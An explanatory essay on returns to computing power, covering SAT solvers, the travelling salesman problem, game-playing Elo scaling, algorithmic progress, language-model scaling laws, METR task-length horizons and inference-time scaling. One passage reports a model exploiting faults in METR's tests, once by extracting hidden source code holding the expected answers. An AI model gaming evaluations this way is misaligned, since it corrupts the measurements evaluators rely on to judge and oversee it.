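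Results from the 2026 SAT Competition suggest that the formulas the best solvers leave unsolved are very hard. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed, the best single-core solver handled 276 formulas with 5,000 seconds for each. The winner on 32 cores solved 300 with 1,000 seconds for each, and the same team's program solved 301 on 800 cores with 200 seconds for each. From one core to 800, the limit per formula rose by a factor of 32, from 5,000 core-seconds to 160,000, but the number of formulas solved rose by only 9 percent. A single processor 32 times faster would probably have done better, since parallel solvers duplicate some of their work. The choice of program also mattered, as the runner-up on 32 cores solved 282 formulas, 18 fewer than the winner on equal hardware. Moving from 32 cores to 800 gave the winning team five times the core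 time per formula and one more solved formula.

### The travelling salesman

The largest exact solution in the sources here is a tour of 85,900 cities. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 136 CPU-years and required analysis tailored to that one instance. At a billion steps per second, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would let an algorithm that always takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities handle only about 62 cities.

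The gap arises because solvers don't check every possible tour. They first solve an easier problem, in which a tour may use fractions of links, to get a lower bound on the length of any real tour. They then raise this bound by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies. When the bound equals the length of the best known tour, that tour is optimal. Otherwise, the difference limits how much the tour could be shortened, which is how researchers know that the tour of 1,904,711 cities is within 0.0474 percent of the optimum.

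Guarantees for approximate algorithms are much weaker. Li, Lynch and colleagues describe a method that takes about n³ steps and always finds a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest one. The world tour's certified gap is about a thousandth of that. Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case, both to approximate and to solve exactly.

### Ratings in chess and Go

Games have no equivalent of a fixed set of formulas, so researchers measure progress by Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

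1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 73 points gives 0.60, a lead of 242 gives 0.80, and a lead of 500 gives 0.95.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in positions examined per second was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. For 104 Go programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points, or 74 per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had expected a similar gain of 200 points from a machine ten times faster.

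Equal rating gains need equal multiples of compute partly because of how programs search. If players have 10 possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore lets a program look two moves further ahead, whatever depth it started from. If each extra move of depth adds about the same number of rating points, every hundredfold increase raises the rating by about the same amount.

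But these figures don't isolate the effect of searching more, because later programs had better software as well as faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. Yet they also cite an experiment suggesting that a modern program on a 1994 home computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did so by examining 200 million positions a second. Software must have contributed far more than one would expect from the remaining 12 percent.

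The straight line through the chess data gives one average slope for very different programs, so it also doesn't show whether each doubling of computing power yields a smaller gain than the last. For any single program the gain must eventually shrink, because nothing can play better than perfectly. In chess it should shrink well before that point, since two programs that rarely make mistakes will mostly draw. Measuring the decline properly requires a game where perfect play is known and one kind of program whose computing power can be varied.

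### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran such an experiment with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Changing the board size is an easy way to adjust the difficulty. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. Saved copies of these networks then played about 700 million games. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones used it to fix the top of the rating scale.

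The networks' ratings stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. While ratings were rising, a network with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each increase in board size, so a thousand times more compute allowed perfect play on a board only about three and a half sizes larger. Because this growth is exponential, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds only a fixed number of board sizes, although the same increase in compute brought large rating gains on a board of a given size.

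Jones compares the two-thirds figure to a lottery. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with two numbers beats a player with one two-thirds of the time, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The odds of winning are proportional to compute, so a tenfold increase adds 400 rating points. The same increase added slightly more in Hex, at 500 points, and less for the chess programs, at 242. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance to the lottery may be a coincidence.

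These relations are logarithmic only when the outcome is a rating. Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes their point that such curves are power laws when playing strength is measured by the odds of winning. Given the slopes above, these odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.6 in chess and 1.25 in Hex.

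Jones also varied how much each network searched before a move. More search raised a network's rating along an S-shaped curve, with little gain at either end. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating, until it was examining only a single position. A network is trained once but searches before every move. If this ratio holds, a tenfold increase in training compute reduces a program's total compute when it would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training compute on search over its lifetime.

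When a program's training curve flattens, the cause may be the size of its network, and a better use of the same computing budget could still bring gains. Neumann and Gros point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other games, improved very little late in training. They leave open whether their own results carry over to these larger games, but if they do, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time.

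### Beyond games

Thompson and colleagues applied the same analysis to three practical fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times more compute | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error 0.33°F smaller | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
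| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power. The evidence is strongest for weather. From 1972 to 2017, the average error of US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. The National Weather Service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Physics accounts for much of the computing power needed, since doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as many calculations.

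The protein and oil figures are much weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to estimate the compute used, including those on both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. For oil, the study planned to cover four companies but covered only BP. It first removed a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year from BP's success rate, which it attributed to easy wells running out. Extending the fitted line to a thousand times more compute would raise the success rate by 129 percentage points, which is impossible.

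The data also don't firmly establish a logarithmic relation. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws as well, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these explain a similar share of the variation. For Go the power law explains 63 percent and the logarithmic fit 49 percent, although shares calculated on different scales aren't strictly comparable. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the observed range. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute raises the score by 3.5 percent, so progress takes large increases in compute under either curve, but each doubling adds more points than the last only under the power law.

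### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms have often made up for these low returns to hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises studies from several areas of computing in which algorithmic progress often had the same effect as doubling compute every one to two years. The rate varies enormously between problems. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 problems that textbooks treat as important. About half the problems had seen little or no improvement, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one.

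The gains also depend on the size of the input. For inputs of a thousand items, algorithms had improved faster than hardware for 18 percent of problems. The share was 30 percent for a million items and 43 percent for a billion. For the median problem, algorithms had improved faster than hardware only at about a trillion items. Improvements were large but rare, averaging 1.44 per problem after the first algorithm.

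Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements in growth rate, which could have been misleading if algorithms with better growth rates also had larger constant factors. They could count the steps for 65 percent of the problems, and found no general increase in constants. They name the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices and its successors as an exception. Its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. Constants may also be worse among the complicated algorithms whose steps they could not count.

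Later work by Thompson's group suggests that limited room remains for such gains on classic problems. Li, Lynch and colleagues report that about half of the problems already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) extended the survey to memory use, where about 80 percent of problems had seen minimal improvement. Accepting approximate answers helps with only about a fifth of 118 problems, but it makes between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones solvable in polynomial time.

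Li, Lynch and colleagues infer that neural networks, which also give approximate answers, will often lack reliable guarantees. This is a reasonable inference about guarantees, but a poor guide to how well approximation works in practice. The 50 percent guarantee allows a tour to be up to 50 percent longer than the shortest possible one, while the world tour is at most 0.0474 percent longer.

### From closed problems to open-ended ones

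For solvers and game programs, typical problems can take far less computation than the worst case, but performance often rises only with the logarithm of computation. Both findings come from problems with fixed rules and a reliable score, and either may not hold for other kinds of problems.

A chess program can try millions of continuations and compute exactly which position each one leads to. AlphaZero produced all its training data by playing against itself. Someone developing a drug or running a company has no exact simulator and has to wait for results from trials or customers. More compute can help choose the next experiment but can't replace them all, so returns may be lower than in games. Weather forecasting is an intermediate case, because forecasts can be scored clearly, but each one starts from measurements by thousands of weather stations, ships and aircraft, and a faster computer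 doesn't add to those measurements.

The successes of SAT solvers also come from a selected set of problems. Engineers choose problems that solvers can handle and rewrite the formulas until they can be solved quickly, while problems nobody managed to express usefully never enter a benchmark. Similarly, Thompson and colleagues studied fields where organisations kept buying computers because it was worth the money.

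Extra compute could also help more in open-ended work than in games. A chess program has to play the position on the board, but a researcher stuck on one problem can switch to an easier one that serves the same purpose. The measurements above don't capture such gains. Jones warned that even the smooth curves for Hex might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules, and there is more reason for caution about tasks where people disagree about what counts as winning.

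## Experiments with more training compute

Language models work on many open-ended tasks that a SAT solver or chess program can't handle, but developers first train them on a narrow task with a reliable score. The model predicts each next token in a text, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent.

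### Training scaling laws

To find out how loss depends on compute, researchers train a series of models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens, and measure each model's loss on text it hasn't seen. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two numbers. The researchers then take the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit a curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual form:

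L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L₀ is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, since nobody can predict every word from the words before it. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which forms a straight line with slope −α on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

The exponent α is small in many experiments with language models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by 11 percent, and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

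Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first systematic study of such curves for language models in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised its advice on how to spend a computing budget. They found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. Developers use these fits to plan large training runs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the experiments are so expensive that few other researchers can study when the laws fail.

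### Where the simple law bends

A power law describes the data much better than some alternatives. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares it with an exponential curve, which would fall to its floor much sooner. When the amount of training data was varied, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. Models that learned to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps, produced power laws about as clean as those for natural language, so the shape doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human writing.

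But one power law often isn't enough. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits its loss curves with two:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the curve flattens as the other term makes up more of the reducible loss. If both terms equal 1 at C = 1 and the exponents are 0.5 and 0.05, a straight line drawn from the slope at that point predicts a reducible loss of 0.16 after a 10,000-fold increase in compute, while the true figure is 0.64.

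The floor causes a similar problem because researchers have to estimate it from the same data. Take these two curves:

- 1.7 + C^(−0.1)
- 1.2 + 1.5·C^(−0.0586)

The two curves never differ by more than 0.02 from C = 1 to C = 1,000, so a noisy experiment might not distinguish them. At C = 10⁹, the first gives 1.83 and can fall by only another 0.13, while the second gives 1.65 and can fall by another 0.45. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that the power-law form is itself an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives. A scaling law that accurately predicts the result of a somewhat larger training run can still be badly wrong about one a million times larger.

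### Why a slow fall in loss need not mean a slow rise in ability

Loss is an average per token, but most useful work requires many tokens to all be right. Suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens, and the model's average loss on them falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The probability that the model writes the whole solution rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By Achille and Soatto's measure, that saves 14 bits of search.

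The same thing happens with the steps of a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This probability is one half when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Improving a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times longer.

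This arithmetic doesn't fully explain rapid growth in task length, because halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps. If errors fell no faster than the reducible loss does with α = 0.05, doubling the length of a task would take about a million times as much compute. For task lengths to grow quickly, errors on the steps that matter have to fall much faster than average loss. That is plausible because many tokens don't affect whether a step is right, and developers also train models directly on tasks with checkable answers. Models can also catch their own mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success rises from 69 to about 693.

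### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve for each model, in which every doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by the same factor. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

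The time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

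*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold a year.

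The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. There was very little data on the longest tasks before the November update. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

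Cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert lists the result as 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 if they are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They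 see no reason to expect the roughly straight line above 30 minutes to continue beyond the longest tasks in the data. If difficulty levelled off at some greater length, the time horizon would rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if difficulty rose steeply, the horizon would stall.

Their data are also evidence against the idea that models fail through random slips. If a model had an even chance on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result for only one task in 32. But on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Over the whole set, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, while the usual fit predicts about 60 percent. Many failures must come from something the model can't do at all, so repeating the attempt or making each step slightly more reliable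 won't always help.

Performance on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance at work. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

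*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's model and 41 times too long for Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap may be exaggerated, because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If more than a fifth of the requests are impossible, no model can succeed at 80 percent of them. But a factor of 30 or 40 is still too large to ignore. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

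### Combined benchmark indices

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because very weak models all score 0 percent on it and very strong ones all score 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and 0 on a hard one, a newer model scores 90 and 20, and the newest scores 100 and 70. The easy test separates the first two models and the hard test separates the last two, so a statistical fit can place all three on one scale.

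The research group Epoch AI used this method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of ability rose two to three times faster for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, than for earlier models. The fourth, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. More training on checkable tasks and more compute at answer time arrived within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

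METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a more recent acceleration. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research.

Plotting the index against compute would be more useful here than plotting it against time, but companies disclose little about the compute used to train closed models, especially recent ones. Plotting it against effective compute would be circular, because estimates of the gain from better algorithms come from benchmark scores.

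A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Epoch AI's own tasks to six models, including the two at the top of the index. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How fast effective compute is growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on growth in three factors. The table shows how much each factor contributes on a logarithmic scale, and how long a thousandfold increase would take if that factor stopped growing and the others continued. If all three kept growing, it would take 2.9 years.

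| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth | Years to 1,000 times more without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 times | 17% | 3.4 |
| More spending | 2.5 times | 38% | 4.6 |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 45% | 5.2 |

Algorithmic progress is the largest factor and the least certain. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work with many benchmarks, that algorithms contribute sixfold growth a year. This would raise total growth to about 22-fold a year. They attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small changes, with few large breakthroughs.

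Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But chip sales imply that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, less than the factor of 3.75 from the table's first two rows combined. Multiplying 2.6 by the threefold gain from algorithms gives about eightfold growth a year. A large company can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

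Spending is the factor most likely to slow down soon. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $2.5 trillion within three years. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving. That may be optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

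### Is intelligence the logarithm of compute?

In 2026 some people argued that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute and data, so exponential growth in compute brings only linear growth in intelligence. In their argument, a model's chance of solving a typical benchmark question follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, rising from 10 to 90 percent over roughly a tenfold increase. A person's chance of solving a question on an IQ test follows a similar curve when plotted against IQ, rising from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 points. Matching the two curves equates each tenfold increase in effective compute with a gain of 50 IQ points.

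At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in compute, or 18 years at the current pace. It would also take about nine tenfold increases in training data if data has to grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies. The supply of human writing can't grow that much, so developers would have to generate most of the data in other ways. Generating data is easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, than in geology or urban planning.

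The evidence for an exchange rate between compute and IQ is weak. Its proponents' estimates range from 25 to 100 points, and models' scores on one set of unpublished IQ questions have risen by only 15 to 20 points a year. People whose IQs differ by 50 points also don't have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use, so raw compute doesn't explain the difference between them.

A more basic objection is to the choice of scale. Test designers choose questions that are difficult but not impossible for current models, and a model that improves on a fixed test has less and less left to gain, so S-shaped curves would appear whether AI was improving slowly or quickly. Scores also show only which of two models is better, not how many times better it is. Any formula that keeps the models in the same order fits the scores equally well, and a different formula can turn a logarithmic curve into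 a straight line or an exponential.

In the argument's own example, the chance of solving a question rises from 10 to 90 percent, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If that takes ten times more compute, the odds grow in proportion to compute raised to the power 1.9, which is faster than compute itself.

| Measure | Effect of ten times more effective compute |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss, with α = 0.05 | Falls by 11% |
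| IQ, at the proposed exchange rate | Rises by 50 points |
| Length of software task, at the 2019–2025 pace | Grows less than fourfold |
| Length of software task, at the 2026 pace | Grows about tenfold |
| Odds of solving a typical benchmark question | Grow about 81-fold |

The rows for task length assume that effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout. If it has recently grown faster, the 2026 figure should be lower.

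This is why Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute may make ability grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between. They think recent progress has been faster than linear over time, since models have been saturating benchmarks more quickly. But that judgment also depends on how hard people made the benchmarks.

The logarithm does matter in practice for a single fixed problem. A tenfold increase in effective compute will often be enough to solve a problem that is just out of reach, but one that needs five further tenfold increases will stay out of reach for years. The value of a tenfold increase therefore depends on how many valuable problems it would make solvable, which neither loss curves nor test scores measure.

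Extrapolating to an IQ of 1,000 goes far beyond any data. The two usual ways of building an IQ scale, ranking people and modelling individual questions, agree between about 70 and 145, and above that there are too few people to check. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which adds 500 points at 50 points per tenfold increase. Nobody has calibrated questions that could distinguish an IQ of 500 from one of 600, so there is no agreed meaning for what a system with such a score could do.

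## Experiments with more compute at answer time

A trained model can also use more compute on each question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, making many attempts or searching among partial solutions. This inference compute brings different returns from training compute, partly because of how language models are built.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that send a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets all tokens draw information in parallel from the tokens before them. The last layer's output determines the next token. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 sequential steps for each token it writes, whether the question is 10 tokens long or 10,000.

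Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the consequences. One pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins these together. It assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits when the input has n tokens. If the number of bits is fixed, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to simulate the model, so one pass can't reliably tell which of two symbols is more common in a long text.

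TC⁰ seems to exclude some simple tasks. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. A patient person can follow the ball, but nobody knows a way to find it for every n using circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements. When they answered immediately, their accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

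This limit depends on an unproven assumption, since no one has proved that TC⁰ and P differ. It also concerns only growth with n, so a model with more layers may follow more swaps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that models' ability to reason in a single pass appears to be improving exponentially, which is consistent with the theorem.

### What written steps add

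A model that writes down intermediate results reads them on its next pass, so the number of sequential steps it performs grows with the length of its reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved in one step.

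The machine's next step depends on the symbol under the head. The transformer has no tape to read, but it can work out the symbol in one pass by adding up the head's moves to get the current position, finding the most recent earlier step at that position, and looking up what the machine wrote there.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on what written steps can compute. A Turing machine can reproduce t written steps on an input of n tokens in about t² + n² steps of its own. The table combines their results with later ones from the survey.

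| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is only 20, so a few dozen words of reasoning add little in theory.

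The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the tokens with the highest score, and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the model can write without limit. All these theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

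Written steps make a transformer as general as an ordinary computer, but some problems still take exponentially many steps. If a problem takes a Turing machine 2ⁿ steps, then by the limit of t² + n², a transformer needs at least about 2^(n/2) written steps. Writing a thousand times more steps therefore raises the largest solvable n by at most about 20.

### Serial and parallel compute

Data centres can add processors much more easily than they can make each one faster, so it matters whether the steps of a calculation can be done at the same time or must be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so working on several at once helps little.

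They call a problem parallel if, for inputs of size n, circuits with a polynomial number of gates can solve it at a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. One of their examples is Rule 110, which computes each row of zeros and ones from the previous row by applying a simple rule to neighbouring cells. A thousand processors can work on one row together, but they can't compute the next row until that one is done. If some problems in P are inherently serial, as most theorists believe, then predicting row n of Rule 110 is one of them. Predicting the motion of many colliding balls is another, because the collisions can be arranged to carry out any computation.

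The term "serial" slightly overstates the mathematical result, because the assumption rules out cutting a million steps to a few hundred rounds but not to 1,000, which would still be a large speed-up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases may be easier to parallelise than the worst ones and that a parallel approximation may be good enough. They also note that for problems outside P, the total amount of work matters more than its order. Exhaustive search, for example, is easy to divide among processors but requires too much work in total.

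In experiments with AI agents, one long run also gives different results from many short ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run. If a task usually takes between 5 and 20 million tokens, 20 runs of one million tokens each will nearly all fail, while a single run of 20 million will usually succeed.

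Long runs have a cost of their own, because attention has to look back over more and more text. In the approximation that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) use in *Large Language Monkeys*, the operations per token are

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × numbers per token × length of text so far)

For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the second term overtakes the first at about 30,000 tokens. Well beyond that length, total compute grows with the square of the text's length, so a thousand times more compute allows a chain of reasoning only about 32 times longer.

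### Longer reasoning

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates from these graphs that a hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on another set of AIME problems, and so did several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Ord adds that some models improve more slowly on some tests or level off below 80 percent.

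More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy started at 28.2 and 24.8 percent respectively, peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are small and now old, so the peak at 12,000 tokens is weak evidence about current models.

The point where the curve flattens depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy on easy arithmetic problems levelled off below 10¹⁶ operations per question, while accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions kept improving with much more compute. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) defines the plateau as the largest token budget that still brings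 a statistically reliable gain over the next smaller one. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the plateau was at 112,000 tokens.

Newer models can use far more compute on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated cyberattacks of up to 32 steps. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI found that newer models kept improving at high compute budgets while older ones gained less, and that no model solved about 8 percent of the tasks until its budget was increased.

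In contrast, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports a plateau for every release period it examined. The two findings are compatible if every model plateaus but better models do so at larger budgets, beyond those AISI tried. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Newer generations improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. The Decoder, reporting on the same tests, adds that tasks that would take a human expert longer also require more tokens.

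### Many independent attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right with probability p = 0.001. If a program makes 1,000 independent guesses, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is right. But without an answer key, the program can't tell which one, so the answer it submits is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

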